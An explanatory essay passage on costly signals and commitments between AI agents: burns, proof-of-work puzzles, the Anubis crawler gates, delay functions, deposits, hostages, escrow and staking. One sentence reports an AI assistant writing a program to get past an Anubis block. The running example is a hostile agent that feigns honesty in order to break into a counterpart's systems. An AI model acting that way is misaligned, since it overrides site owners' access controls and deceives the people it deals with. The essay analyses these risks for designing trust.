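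B has to make sure that A made up the address. An address that starts with "1Burn" proves little, because A could generate keys until one gave such an address, which takes an ordinary computer minutes. In 2020, the cryptographers Kostis Karantias, Aggelos Kiayias and Dionysis Zindros described a better method. A writes down the purpose of the burn, such as "for the exchange with B", computes its hash, flips one bit and uses the result as the address. Nobody can find a key for that address, and A can't reuse the same burn as a sacrifice for a different deal with someone else.

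### What the burn costs this sender

Suppose A offers to burn 60,000 hours of processor time. At a cloud provider's list price of $1 an hour, that time would cost $60,000. But A owns the processors, which would otherwise sit idle. Each draws one kilowatt, including cooling, and A pays 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, so the burn costs A only $9,000.

| Where A gets the processor time | What the burn costs A |
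|---|---|
| A rents it, or uses machines it could have rented out for every hour | $60,000 |
| A uses its own machines, which it could have rented out for 40% of the hours | $29,400 |
| A uses its own idle machines | $9,000 |
| A uses free cloud credits that are about to expire | Nothing |
| A uses other people's machines without permission | Next to nothing |

B receives the same solved puzzle in every case. It can treat the electricity bill as a rough minimum for A's cost only if A pays the bill. The work may also have a second use, in schemes that the cryptographers Markus Jakobsson and Ari Juels called "bread pudding protocols". If A's puzzle doubles as Bitcoin mining, A may earn back most of what it spends.

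Specialized hardware can solve a puzzle for a tiny fraction of its list price. Suppose B assumes that A will use ordinary processor cores, which each compute 50 million hashes a second and rent for 5 cents an hour. A $60,000 puzzle then takes about 2 × 10^17 tries. A Bitcoin mining machine computes around 200 trillion hashes a second, so if the puzzle has the same form as Bitcoin's, it can solve the puzzle in 18 minutes with 16 cents' worth of electricity.

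Puzzles that depend on memory speed narrow the gap between fast and slow machines, because memory speed varies less from one machine to another than processor speed does. *On Memory-Bound Functions for Fighting Spam*, a 2003 paper, describes a puzzle that took only about four times as long on a 233-megahertz set-top box as on a workstation with a clock 13 times as fast.

Computing also gets cheaper. If the price of a hash halves every two years, a puzzle that costs $60,000 today will cost $15,000 in four years. B therefore has to reset the difficulty for each offer. If A points to work it did four years ago, B should value that work at the prices A faced then.

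Money is easier to value. Burning $60,000 of a widely traded coin normally costs A $60,000, because A could have sold the coins. But if A stole the coins and exchanges refuse to accept them, A gives up much less than the market price. The same is true if A issued the coin itself and hardly anyone trades it, because A could never have sold $60,000 worth at the quoted price.

A burn also benefits everyone who still holds the coin. Suppose a coin's total supply is worth $2,000,000 and A burns $60,000 worth. If the total value stays the same, the remaining coins gain $60,000. If A's owner holds 40% of the remaining coins, the owner gets $24,000 back and the burn costs it $36,000. If B holds 10%, B gains $6,000 and has a reason to ask for burns whether or not it learns anything about A from them. If the total supply were worth $1 trillion, a holder of $1 million worth would gain 6 cents from the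 same burn.

### Charging for e-mail

Proof of work ran into these problems in its original use, stopping spam. Laurie and Clayton (2004), in *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work*, calculated how hard the puzzle would have to be. A spammer's machine cost about $1 a day to run, and they assumed the spammer wanted another $1 in profit. Spammers had once charged as much as 0.1 cents per message and might do so again. At that price, the puzzle would have to limit each machine to 2,000 messages a day, or 43 seconds of work per message.

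Spammers would buy fast machines, and even with a memory-based puzzle, an honest sender's machine might be four times slower. That sender could then manage only 500 messages a day, about eight times the 60 or so legitimate messages an average computer sent daily, not counting mailing lists.

Spammers could also make hijacked machines do the work. Laurie and Clayton assumed a million such machines and aimed to cut spam to 1% of legitimate mail. That target limited each machine to 250 messages a day, which required a puzzle that took 346 seconds to solve.

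They examined the mail of about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider to see whom such limits would affect. The harder puzzle would have kept 1.56% of customers from sending their usual daily mail, and the easier one 0.62%. Many people turn on a computer shortly before they write, so hourly limits matter more than daily ones. Measured hourly, the harder puzzle would have inconvenienced 13% of users and the easier one 5%.

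Back objected that senders might do proof of work only for their first message to a stranger. Laurie replied in *Proof-of-work analysis* (2004) that such additions might change the figures but would bring new complications, and that proof of work could not be a complete solution by itself. According to CircleID, a site about internet infrastructure, Dwork came to agree that hijacked machines made proof of work unusable for e-mail.

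A's offer to B is a kind of introduction that A makes only once, so an honest A could solve a much harder puzzle than someone who sends 60 messages a day. But stolen processor time is still a problem, because a hostile A is more likely to use it than an honest one. The same puzzle might then cost an honest A $9,000 and a hostile A almost nothing, when B needs it to cost the hostile one more.

### Gates against AI crawlers

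Since 2025, many websites have put hash puzzles in front of their pages to keep out programs that collect text for AI companies. The best-known tool for this is Anubis, which the programmer Xe Iaso released in January 2025. According to 404 Media's *The Open-Source Software Saving the Internet From AI Bot Scrapers*, people had downloaded it nearly 200,000 times within months, and its users included GNOME, which makes a desktop for Linux.

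A visitor's browser has to find a number that gives a hash with several leading zeros. The zeros are hexadecimal digits, so each extra one makes the puzzle 16 times harder. Visitors who succeed get a pass that lasts a week.

The gate worked well at first. Slashdot reported that only about 3.2% of requests to GNOME's code site passed the puzzle. But the computation required for hashing may have had little to do with this. Iaso explained in *Block AI scrapers with Anubis* that the most common crawlers could not run JavaScript, the language browsers use to solve the puzzle. Anubis lets through any crawler that solves it.

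In *Anubis*, the security researcher Tavis Ormandy estimated the cost of solving Anubis's challenge for every website that used it. He took the project's 11,508 stars on GitHub, a site for sharing code, as a stand-in for the number of websites. A free cloud machine could compute about two million hashes a second, so it would need about six minutes to earn a week's pass to every site. He put the cost at approximately $0. He also found that he could use the same challenge to get a second pass the next day, an error that Anubis's maintainer fixed within minutes of his report.

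Ormandy assumed that a crawler needs one pass per site. A Hacker News user, replying to a website operator called Symbiote, pointed out that a crawler which spreads its requests over 500,000 internet addresses needs 500,000 passes. That raises the cost far above Ormandy's figure, to about 10 cents per site, or $1,000 for all of them, which is still very little for a company that trains AI models.

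Honest visitors wait longer than crawlers do. Zakaria (2026), in *Who does Anubis actually stop?*, compared an ordinary browser with a program written to solve the challenge. The table gives his estimates for four and five zeros and extends them to six, assuming the same speeds.

| Leading zeros | Average tries | Purpose-built program | Browser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 65,536 | 1.3 milliseconds | 0.13 seconds |
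| 5 | 1,048,576 | 20 milliseconds | 2 seconds |
| 6 | 16,777,216 | 0.3 seconds | 34 seconds |

Loading pages and scripts adds to the delay, so Zakaria estimates that a person notices a wait of 1 to 5 seconds for a four-zero puzzle. If people solved ten million of these puzzles a day at two seconds each, they would spend a combined total of about 230 years on them every year.

Site operators have found that they can't simply make the puzzle harder. Ryabitsev-Prime, who runs servers for the Linux kernel project, saw crawlers solving puzzles with five zeros and said that with six, only "extremely patient people" could use the site. Corbet, an editor at the Linux news site LWN, noted that crawler operators run their crawlers on other people's computers, so they have little reason to care about wasted processor time.

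The gates still help. Scrappey's *What is Anubis firewall* cites a statement by Codeberg, a code-hosting site, that Anubis blocked most crawlers for several months before they learned to solve its puzzles. Ryabitsev-Prime wrote that Anubis and an analysis of suspicious requests together removed about 45% of requests to the kernel servers. He estimated that crawlers still made about seven million requests a day and used a third of the servers' capacity.

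These results suggest that Anubis mostly stops crawlers whose programmers haven't bothered to adapt them. Adapting them is also getting easier. When Anubis blocked Zakaria's AI assistant from a discussion it needed to read, the assistant wrote a program to get past it.

### Effort when AI does the work

People also use effort as a signal, and AI directly reduces the effort required. *Undermining Mental Proof* (Wojtowicz and DeDeo, 2025) gives the example of an apology. To describe in detail how you hurt a friend, you have to think about it, which takes effort and shows that you understand what you did. Your friend can take this as evidence that you value the relationship. If a chatbot can write an equally detailed apology in seconds, the detail no longer shows that you understand what you did or value the relationship.

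Whether the signal still works depends on how much time AI saves each type of applicant. Suppose a thoughtful letter takes a committed applicant one hour and an uncommitted one four. If AI halves both times, the uncommitted applicant still spends longer, but the gap is smaller, so the letter can distinguish the two only when the stakes are lower. If both can produce the letter in a minute, it no longer distinguishes them.

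Data from Freelancer.com, where people bid for short jobs, suggest that this has happened to application letters. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) measured how closely applications for coding jobs matched the job description. Before language models became common, tailoring an application better by one standard deviation raised a worker's chance of being hired as much as lowering the bid by $26, on bids of $30 to $250. Tailoring also predicted whether the worker would complete the job, but it no longer did once language models were common. In a simulation without this signal, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

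In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) studied the same site's launch of a tool that writes applications. The correlation between tailoring a letter and hearing back from an employer fell by 52%. It also fell for letters written without the tool, because employers couldn't tell which were which, so workers who tailored their own letters lost the benefit of doing so. Employers relied more on workers' reputation scores, which are harder to fake but favor people already established on the site. The study found no change in overall hiring or wages, although it covers only the first months after the launch.

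AI doesn't always make signals worse. *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright, 2026) describes experiments on hiring and start-up investing in which access to ChatGPT made employers and investors 4% to 9% less accurate at judging applicants. But it made them more accurate at judging applicants from countries where English is not the main language. One plausible reason is that poor English had been hiding those applicants' ability.

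Writing costs A almost nothing. A may have spent 30 cents on a 20,000-word plan it sends B for protecting B's data. The plan may be useful and may show that A understands B's systems, but a hostile A would understand them too.

Payments between agents carry more weight than words, but they don't guarantee cooperation. *From Apology to Action* (2026) tested language models that could apologize to each other and pay compensation. With some models, payment often coincided with renewed cooperation, but in other cases the agents kept working against each other after one had apologized and paid.

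### Waiting that copies cannot shorten

Fifty instances of A can divide a hash puzzle among themselves and finish about 50 times sooner. A verifiable delay function prevents this, because each step needs the result of the one before. Dan Boneh and colleagues defined such functions in 2018. They build on a puzzle that Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner proposed in 1996, which consists of squaring a number over and over. Benjamin Wesolowski added a short proof that lets others check the result quickly. In a version for A and B, it works like this:

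1. B multiplies two large secret primes to get a number *N*, and sends A both *N* and a fresh random number *x*.
2. A squares *x*, divides by *N* and keeps the remainder. It then squares the remainder and does the same again, *T* times in all, and sends B the final result *y*.
3. B sends A a random prime *p*.
4. A divides 2^*T* by *p*, which gives a whole number *q* and a remainder *r*. It computes *x*^*q*, again keeping only the remainder after division by *N*, and sends B the result *z*.
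5. B works out *r* for itself and checks that *z*^*p* × *x*^*r* leaves the remainder *y* when divided by *N*.

Squaring *x* a total of *T* times gives *x* to the power 2^*T*. Since 2^*T* = *qp* + *r*, an honest A always passes the check. With *N* = 253, *x* = 3 and five squarings, A gets the remainders 9, 81, 236, 36 and 31. If B picks *p* = 5, then *q* = 6 and *r* = 2, because 2^5 = 32 = 6 × 5 + 2. A computes 3^6 and sends the remainder, 223. B finds that 223^5 × 3^2 also leaves 31. B saves no work with numbers this small, but with hundreds of billions of squarings its check takes well under a second.

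Anyone who knows the two prime factors of *N* can skip nearly all the squarings, so A must not know them. If A also wants to convince other parties, B must not be able to give A the primes. The participants could create *N* in a joint ceremony like Zcash's. The Chia blockchain, which has used Wesolowski's method since 2021, avoids the problem by using a different kind of arithmetic that involves no secret primes.

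If A can do one squaring in a microsecond, about 605 billion squarings take seven days, however many instances it runs. Faster hardware does shorten the wait. In 1999, Rivest published a puzzle of about 80 trillion squarings that he expected to take 35 years. Bernard Fabrot, a programmer, solved it in 2019 after running an ordinary processor for about three and a half years. Another team using specialized chips was about to finish after two months. B should therefore set the number of squarings for the fastest hardware A might have, which means an honest A with an ordinary processor will wait longer.

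The wait itself costs A very little. Running one processor core for a week might use 50 cents' worth of electricity, and A's other instances can keep earning. A can also run 50 delays at once for 50 counterparts, so a week of waiting for B doesn't show that A gave B a week it could have given to someone else. An agent that can pause also doesn't have to sit through the time as a person would.

The wait does delay A's deal by a week. At 10% interest a year, that costs an honest A about $150 on its $80,000 and a hostile A about $575 on its $300,000. The difference is larger if the hostile plan might stop working during the delay. If A's tool relies on a software flaw that B has a 5% chance of fixing in any given week, that risk costs a hostile A $15,000 in expected gains for each week of delay and an honest A nothing. B can raise that chance by using the week to update its software.

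If B only wants A to wait, B can time the wait with its own clock. The delay function is useful when B wasn't there at the start, or when A has to show a third party that the time has passed. In either case, the starting number must be one that nobody could have known earlier, such as a value from the latest block of a public blockchain.

A delay can also work against B. Suppose A deletes its intrusion tool and B then makes A wait 30 days before the exchange begins. A can rebuild the tool in 21 days, so it will have a working copy again before B shares any data. Any waiting period should therefore come before the deletion.

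## How large a sacrifice must be, and by whose valuation

The 60,000 idle processor hours in the earlier example would rent for $60,000, but burning them cost A only $9,000. If B thinks A is as likely to have rented the processors as to have used idle ones, it will estimate A's loss at $34,500. B could still lose $1,000,000 in a break-in, regardless of how much A lost.

| Figure | Amount here | What it decides |
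|---|---|---|
| Market price | $60,000 | Whether A buys back what it gave up |
| Worth to A | $9,000 | Whether A makes the offer |
| B's estimate of that worth | $34,500 | Whether the offer changes B's mind about A |
| Harm to B if A betrays it | $1,000,000 | How sure B must be before it agrees |

Assume again that B gains $80,000 from an honest exchange and loses $1,000,000 in a break-in. If one in ten agents like A is hostile, B loses $28,000 on average by agreeing (0.9 × $80,000 − 0.1 × $1,000,000). B should agree only if it puts the chance that A is hostile below 7.4%. If a break-in cost B only $500,000, the limit would be about 14%, and B could agree without any sacrifice from A.

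A hostile A compares the sacrifice with its own gain, so losing $300,000 would be enough to deter it. B doesn't need to demand a sacrifice as large as the harm it fears.

An honest A should sacrifice something whose value B can judge. A will gain less trust by destroying notes that are worth $40,000 to it but look worthless to B than by burning $20,000 in a widely traded coin.

### Why no burn separates the two types

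Even if B can value a burn exactly, no amount works in this exchange.

| A burns | Honest A's profit if B agrees | Hostile A's profit if B agrees |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | $30,000 | $250,000 |
| $80,000 | $0 | $220,000 |
| $150,000 | −$70,000 | $150,000 |
| $300,000 | −$220,000 | $0 |

An honest A will burn at most $80,000, and a hostile A can match any burn up to that amount. B learns nothing from such a burn and still expects to lose $28,000, so it should decline.

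Patell and Guest prove a general version of this for states. In their model, one state is about to gain overwhelming power through AI, and its rival doesn't know whether it is restrained or aggressive. The rival can start a preventive war, which costs each side *c*, or it can wait. If it waits, an aggressive state gains *V* by using its power, while a restrained state gains nothing from doing so. Now suppose the first state can pay a sunk cost *m* to show restraint. For the payment to tell the types apart, two things must be true:

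- The restrained state would rather pay than face a war, so *m* is at most *c*.
- The aggressive state would rather face a war than pay, so *m* is at least *c* + *V*.

They can't both hold if *V* is greater than zero. In A's case, *c* is the $80,000 that either type loses if B declines, and *V* is the extra $220,000 that a hostile A gains by breaking in. These values give the same limits as before, $80,000 and $300,000. Paying in installments doesn't help, because A owes the installments whether or not it betrays B.

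Patell and Guest add that any fixed cost matters less to an actor as it grows more powerful. A sum that is large today could be trivial to a country that AI has made much richer. Similarly, suppose A burns $60,000 in return for lasting access to B's systems, and a year later those systems hold data that a hostile A could sell for $3,000,000. The burn has then fallen from 20% of the prize to 2%.

The sender's intentions can also change after it makes its sacrifice, as when a government changes leaders or an owner retrains an agent or gives it new instructions. In the model, if a restrained state might turn aggressive, its rival should wait only if the chance of this is no greater than what the rival would lose in a war divided by what it would lose if attacked. B's limit is again 7.4%, so even if B knew that A was honest today, it should decline if A had a one-in-ten chance of turning hostile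 before the exchange ended. Such a change is less likely in seven days than over a ten-year treaty.

### When burning money does work

The proof works only if the hostile type can do everything the honest type can. A hostile A can always keep to the deal and earn $80,000, so B's trust is worth at least that much to it. Some dishonest agents don't have this option.

Suppose three in ten hostile agents are amateurs. They would do B the same damage, but they have no useful data to exchange and could sell what they stole for only $30,000. If B demands a $35,000 burn, the amateurs stay away, though the more capable hostile agents still get through. The share of hostile agents among those who make the offer falls from 10% to 7.2%, just below B's limit. B now gains about $2,000 on average by agreeing, and an honest A keeps $45,000.

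A sunk cost also works if the same action is much more expensive for the hostile type. The week's delay costs a hostile A more, but only about $15,600, and it would have to cost at least $300,000 for the signal to work.

Finally, a burn that costs everyone the same can work if the senders with the most to gain from being believed are the ones telling the truth, as with Rasmusen's job applicants. De Haan, Offerman and Sloof (2011), in *Money talks?*, tested such a case in the laboratory, using a model by the political theorists David Austen-Smith and Jeffrey Banks. The sender learns a number *t* between 0 and 10, and the receiver has to guess it. The receiver wants to be right, but the sender wants the guess to be too high by *b*. Each player's loss is the square of the distance between the guess and the number that player wants.

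A sender with a high number loses the most from a low guess, so it will burn more to prevent one. In one equilibrium, each sender burns 2*bt*, where *t* is its number, and so reveals that number exactly. If *b* is 1, a sender with the number 7 burns 14. To pass as an 8, it would have to burn 2 more to avoid a loss of only 1.

Participants mostly preferred free messages, which were more informative than standard theory predicts. When the players' interests diverged further, senders with high numbers began to burn money. They burned much less than full separation requires, but receivers still found them more credible. The results best fit a model in which senders dislike lying.

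### Reducing what betrayal is worth

B doesn't have to guess A's intentions if the sacrifice makes betrayal unprofitable. Suppose A deletes its tool and can't restore it during the seven days. A hostile A could still resell B's data on the first day for $40,000, but B would notice and end the exchange. A earns $80,000 by keeping to the deal, so even a hostile A would keep to it.

B should therefore judge this sacrifice by how much A could still gain from betrayal. A can give up as little as the $9,200 that deletion costs it, provided betrayal afterward pays less than $80,000. If a weaker tool only makes the break-in less likely to succeed, and a failed attempt earns nothing, the chance of success has to fall below 27%. Moonshot's removal of hacking data, which left its model at 81%, would be far too small.

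B can also reduce the prize itself. If B can disconnect its most valuable systems for a week at a cost of $5,000, this may protect B more cheaply than A's deletion would, and B doesn't have to verify anything. But if B also cuts back the exchange so far that honest dealing earns A only $30,000, A would do better to resell the data for $40,000.

These comparisons assume that a hostile A wants money. If it wants to hurt B, a profit of $80,000 may not restrain it, and B has to consider how much harm A could still do. Unlike burning money, deleting the tool limits that harm.

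Patell and Guest discuss a military version, active shields, which Eric Drexler proposed in the 1980s. These weapons can fire only in response to an attack. A restrained state gives up little by relying on them, because they still defend it, but an aggressive state loses the ability to strike first. A simpler restriction would disable a missile when it enters a rival's airspace. The software then has to determine only the missile's location, which is easier than determining who attacked first.

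Rivals would have to check that nobody could remove the restrictions and that the state had few unrestricted weapons. But the guarantee might not have to be complete, since it could be enough that a first strike would probably fail.

A could similarly change its tool so that it won't run against B's systems, and keep selling security tests to others. This would cost an honest A almost nothing and a hostile A $220,000, the difference between what it could earn by breaking in and by keeping to the deal. As with deletion, the weakness is that A may have an unmodified copy.

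### Must an honest signal be wasteful?

Biologists have long disagreed about whether a signal that costs an honest sender nothing can be reliable. In 1975, Amotz Zahavi proposed that animals' signals are honest because they are costly. Under this Handicap Principle, a peacock's train shows that he is healthy because a weak peacock couldn't bear the burden. In 1990, Alan Grafen published a mathematical model that many biologists took as proof of the principle.

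Penn and Számadó (2019), in *The Handicap Principle*, argue that the principle is wrong and trace how it became accepted anyway. They and other critics hold that signals stay honest because of the cost a cheat would incur, which an honest sender may never incur.

Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, support this with a general proof. Consider a chick begging its parent for food. The chick gets a benefit *G*(*z*) from an amount of food *z*, and the parent does best to give it an amount *ẑ* that depends on its condition. Left to itself, the chick would ask for more. Begging also has an effect *T* on the chick, which can be a cost or a benefit. For honest begging to be the chick's best choice, *T* must have this form near *ẑ*:

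*T*(*z*) = *D* − *G*′(*ẑ*)(*z* − *ẑ*) − (½*G*″(*ẑ*) + *ε*)(*z* − *ẑ*)² + …

Here *G*′ and *G*″ are the slope and curvature of the benefit, and *ε* is any positive number. When we add *T* to *G*, the second term cancels the slope, so the chick gains nothing by asking for slightly more. The third term turns any small departure from *ẑ* into a loss. The remaining term, *D*, is the effect on a chick that begs honestly. *D* does not depend on how much the chick asks for, so it does not affect the choice, and it can be a cost, zero or a benefit.

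In some models, costs and benefits multiply instead of adding, as when an animal must survive to mate. *D* then affects the other terms, but honest signals that cost nothing are still possible.

Burned money resembles *D*, because A has already spent the money when it decides whether to betray B. A restriction on the tool resembles the other terms, which matter only to a sender that acts dishonestly.

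The critics accept Grafen's requirement that a stronger signal cost a low-quality sender more than a high-quality one. But Számadó and colleagues trace his conclusion that honest signals must be costly to two further assumptions, that a stronger signal always costs more and that the weakest senders send no signal and bear no cost. Honest senders do bear a cost when both assumptions are true.

Observations of animals don't fit the Handicap Principle well either. Begging burdens chicks much less than biologists had assumed, and peacocks with longer trains take off faster than those with shorter ones. *The balance model of honest sexual signaling* (Fromhage and Henshaw, 2022) offers another explanation for large displays. Suppose an animal divides its energy between display and survival, and its number of offspring depends on the product of the two. It does best to split its energy evenly, putting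 5 units into each if it has 10 and 3 into each if it has 6. The size of the display then reveals how much energy the animal had, even though it wasted none.

*Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling* (Számadó, Samu and Takács, 2022) tested the two views on 196 students in Budapest. Each sender secretly had either high or low quality and sent either a strong or a weak signal. Every sender wanted a prize of 1,200 forints, but the receiver earned money only by giving the prize to high-quality senders and refusing it to the others. The experiment varied what high-quality senders paid for the strong signal and, separately, how much more the strong signal cost than the weak one.

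| Condition | Honest signals | Correct decisions by receivers |
|---|---|---|
| High-quality senders earn 100 forints from the strong signal | 59% | 55% |
| It costs them nothing | 57% | 53% |
| It costs them 100 forints | 60% | 52% |
| Both signals cost the same | 49% | 48% |
| The strong signal costs everyone 1,500 forints more | 56% | 52% |
| It costs low-quality senders 1,500 forints more and high-quality senders 200 more | 71% | 58% |

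The amount honest senders paid had no significant effect. Honesty rose most when the strong signal cost low-quality senders more than the prize was worth but was still worthwhile for the others. Even then, receivers were right only 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. So B can't assume that agents will behave as the theory predicts just because the incentives are right.

### How receivers read a cost

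A sacrifice also has to persuade whoever sees it, but experiments suggest that people often don't respond to costs as the theory assumes. Quek (2016), in *Are Costly Signals More Credible?*, had participants play games in which one side threatened the other. Senders whom the experiment made more determined were more likely to sink costs to show it. But receivers were no more likely to back down when they saw a sunk cost, even though the game's only separating equilibrium required them to back down. About half backed down when the threat cost nothing.

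In the later survey experiments on his four kinds of cost, Quek told 1,707 American adults about a country threatening war over a piece of territory. The threat had cost the country, or would cost it, 0, 2 or 10 on a scale from 0 to 10. Participants then rated how likely the country was to carry out the threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

| Kind of cost | No cost | Low cost | High cost |
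|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

A low cost made the threat more believable only if the country could recover it by carrying out the threat. With the other kinds of cost, a low-cost threat scored slightly below a free one, although the differences could be due to chance. Participants knew the scale went up to 10, so a cost of only 2 possibly made the country look half-hearted. An offer from A to burn $2,000 could also look half-hearted if B knows that its trust is worth $80,000 to an honest A.

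Wording also affected the scores. A free threat is the same threat in all four experiments, but its average score ranged from 3.11 to 4.45. This gap is larger than the effect of a high cost in every experiment except the one on reducible costs.

People seem to understand penalties for breaking one's word better than they understand sunk costs. Takei, Moon and Imada (2026), in *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary*, asked 1,404 Americans to imagine that another country had a dispute with the United States over a military base. Some read that its leader threatened to remove the base by force and then backed down. Others read that the leader made no threat. Those who read about the empty threat were 29 percentage points less likely to expect the leader's own people to approve. It made little difference whether the country was a democracy or a dictatorship. The study didn't vary the size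 of the penalty, so it can't show how large a penalty has to be.

Politicians may interpret costs somewhat better than Quek's receivers did. Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018), in *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, surveyed members of the Knesset, Israel's parliament, and found that both sunk costs and tied hands affected how determined they thought another country was. The size of the effect depended on the politicians' outlook on foreign policy, not on their military or political experience. The same sacrifice might therefore persuade one counterpart but not another.

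These experiments mostly concern threats, while A is trying to reassure B, which may be harder. *Quick on the Draw*, a survey experiment on the American public, found that people saw mobilizing even a small part of an army as a sign of hostility, but didn't see removing even a large part as conciliatory. If B reacts the same way, an honest A may have to give up more than the calculations suggest, and it can't give up more than $80,000.

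The receivers in all these studies were people. If B is a program, its owner can test it before the exchange by varying the amounts and wording of the offer. B's response should depend on what A would lose or could still gain, not on the wording.

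## Deposits, hostages and disclosures that the agent cannot take back

A backup doesn't help A if A has pledged something that another party controls. If A leaves $300,000 with a third party, the number of copies A runs doesn't matter, because there is still only one balance and A can't reach it. The main weakness of burning money is that it costs an honest agent as much as a hostile one. A deposit avoids this because an honest A gets it back.

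### The deposit rule

Suppose A deposits an amount *D* and loses it if B detects a break-in, which happens with probability *q*. If A keeps to the deal, it earns $80,000 and recovers *D*. If it breaks in, it earns $300,000 and recovers *D* only if nobody catches it. Keeping to the deal pays better when

80,000 + *D* > 300,000 + (1 − *q*) × *D*

which simplifies to *q* × *D* > 220,000. The chance of detection times the deposit must exceed the extra gain from betrayal. If B would detect a break-in 80% of the time, the deposit has to be more than $275,000.

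An honest A gives up only the use of the money. At 6% interest a year, locking up $275,000 for three months costs it $4,125.

| Chance of detection | Smallest deposit that deters A | Cost to an honest A over three months |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $220,000 | $3,300 |
| 80% | $275,000 | $4,125 |
| 50% | $440,000 | $6,600 |
| 20% | $1,100,000 | $16,500 |
| 5% | $4,400,000 | $66,000 |

In the top row's case, a giver that abuses trust always loses its pledge. *Commitments by Hostage Posting* (Raub, 2009) states that the pledge must then be worth more to the giver than what it would gain from the abuse.

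The deposit doesn't reveal A's type. With enough money at stake, even a hostile A does best by keeping to the deal, so both types pay the deposit and keep to the deal. Patell and Guest prove the same for states. In their model, a deposit larger than the gain from aggression restrains even an aggressive state. It can separate the two types only if the aggressive state would rather have a war now than leave its advantage unused.

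A's amateur rivals in the earlier example are in a similar position. They have no data to exchange, so they gain nothing from an honest deal and $30,000 from a dishonest one. If 80% of cheating is detected, a deposit just over $37,500 deters them. The deposit costs an honest A about $560 in interest, compared with $35,000 for the burn that had the same effect.

The deposit has to outlast the seven-day exchange because B may discover a break-in weeks later. If B would detect only half of all break-ins within the week and A gets its money back on day eight, the deposit must exceed $440,000. But a week's interest on that sum is only about $500, so if A has plenty of money, it might prefer a large deposit for a week to a smaller one for three months.

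Copying still matters in one respect, because instances of A can pledge the same deposit more than once. If 50 instances pledge the same $275,000 to 50 counterparts, they can gain an extra $11 million by betraying everyone on the same day. B should therefore insist on a deposit that covers its exchange alone, and should ask whose money is at stake. If A borrowed the deposit from a lender that can't recover it from A or its owner, the lender bears the loss.

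### Pledges that tempt the holder

Whoever holds a cash deposit has a reason to keep it. In *The Hostage Problem*, the economist David Friedman describes a buyer who pays a deposit on a delivery of rice. The seller can keep the deposit and sell the rice to someone else. If the buyer instead leaves his eldest son with the seller, he has just as much reason to honor the contract, but the seller gains nothing by keeping the boy.

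Economists borrowed the word "hostage" for such pledges. *Credible Commitments* (Williamson, 1983) used the idea to explain how companies support deals that would otherwise be too risky, and *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (Williamson, 1985) developed it further. In Williamson's model, a buyer orders goods that the producer can make only with specialized equipment, and the buyer may later cancel.

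Suppose the equipment costs $100,000 and has no other use, and making the goods costs another $50,000. The buyer agrees to pay $150,000 on delivery or to forfeit $100,000 if it cancels. The producer breaks even in both cases. The buyer will take the goods whenever they are worth more than $50,000 to it, which is exactly when they are worth making. Without the pledge, the producer would have to charge more to cover canceled orders, and the buyer would cancel some orders that were worth filling.

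In this model, the ideal pledge is worth as much to the producer as to the buyer, so cash would be perfect. Williamson objects that a producer could provoke a cancellation to collect the cash, for instance by withholding information or doing the bare minimum. He compares the buyer to a king who loves his two daughters equally and must give one up as a hostage. The king should offer the ugly one, because her captor will be less tempted to keep her.

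A pledge that is worthless to the holder can screen out unreliable partners, but it doesn't compensate the holder for a betrayal. Williamson's producer wants both screening and compensation, and so would B.

Parisi (2017) calls a pledge "collateral" if both sides value it about equally, and a "hostage" if it matters mainly to the giver. He notes that a hostage may have no market price, so the holder can't easily tell how much the giver would mind losing it.

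King Stephen of England made the mistake of accepting a hostage whom the giver considered replaceable. As Friedman tells it, John Marshal promised in the twelfth century to surrender a castle if no help came within three days, and gave the king his son William as a hostage. John used the time to bring in troops and supplies. When Stephen threatened to kill the boy, John replied that he had the tools to make more sons. An agent that offers one of its instances as a hostage could give the same reply with more justification, because it can replace the instance by copying itself.

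Stephen didn't kill William, whom he had come to like. A hostage therefore also fails if the giver correctly guesses that the holder won't carry out the threat.

A could pledge several things besides cash:

| Pledge | What A loses | What the holder gains by keeping it |
|---|---|---|
| $275,000 in cash | $275,000 | $275,000 |
| Servers in the holder's building | The price of replacements and the earnings missed meanwhile | The use of the servers or their resale price |
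| Prepaid computing time that only A can use | What A would otherwise pay for that time | Nothing, unless the holder sold A the time |
| The power to close A's payment account | Business lost until A can open another | Nothing |

The last pledge is the closest to Williamson's princess. A has to pledge the power to revoke a credential, since it loses nothing by giving the holder a copy of a key it still has. The company that issued the account could agree to close it if an arbitrator rules against A. As with a staked name, A loses little if it already has a second account. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) suggests the third kind of pledge, a bond of processor hours or credits for running AI models, but leaves the detailed design for later.

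### Escrow

In an escrow, an independent party holds the pledge and decides who gets it. With digital money, A and B can arrange this so that no one can take the deposit alone:

1. A, B and an arbitrator each create a key, and A sends the deposit to an address that any two of the three keys can unlock.
2. They agree on what counts as a betrayal and how long B has to report one.
3. If B reports nothing by the deadline, A and B use their keys to return the money to A.
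4. If they disagree, the arbitrator examines the evidence and uses its key together with the winner's.

Gatta and colleagues describe one of the emerging standards for such arrangements between AI agents, an Ethereum proposal from February 2026 called ERC-8183. A client locks up the payment for a job, an agent submits its work, and an evaluator either releases the payment or refunds it. This protects the client from paying for bad work. It wouldn't protect B from a break-in, because A would lose at most its payment. If the payment were $80,000, a hostile A would still net $220,000.

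### Staking and automatic forfeiture

Blockchains can also confiscate a deposit without an arbitrator. Ethereum's validators are programs that take turns proposing and approving blocks of transactions, and their operators lock up at least 32 ether for each one. If a validator signs two conflicting blocks for the same turn, anyone can submit the two signatures as proof. The network then takes part of the deposit and expels the validator. The penalty rises when many validators break the rules around the same time, and it can reach the entire deposit, so an operator with thousands of validators can't treat a coordinated attack as a series of small fines.

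Ethereum has penalized several hundred validators in this way, mostly for accidents. A common mistake is to start a backup copy of a validator while the original is still running, so that the two sign different messages. In September 2025, 39 validators lost part of their stakes in one day after the companies running them made errors.

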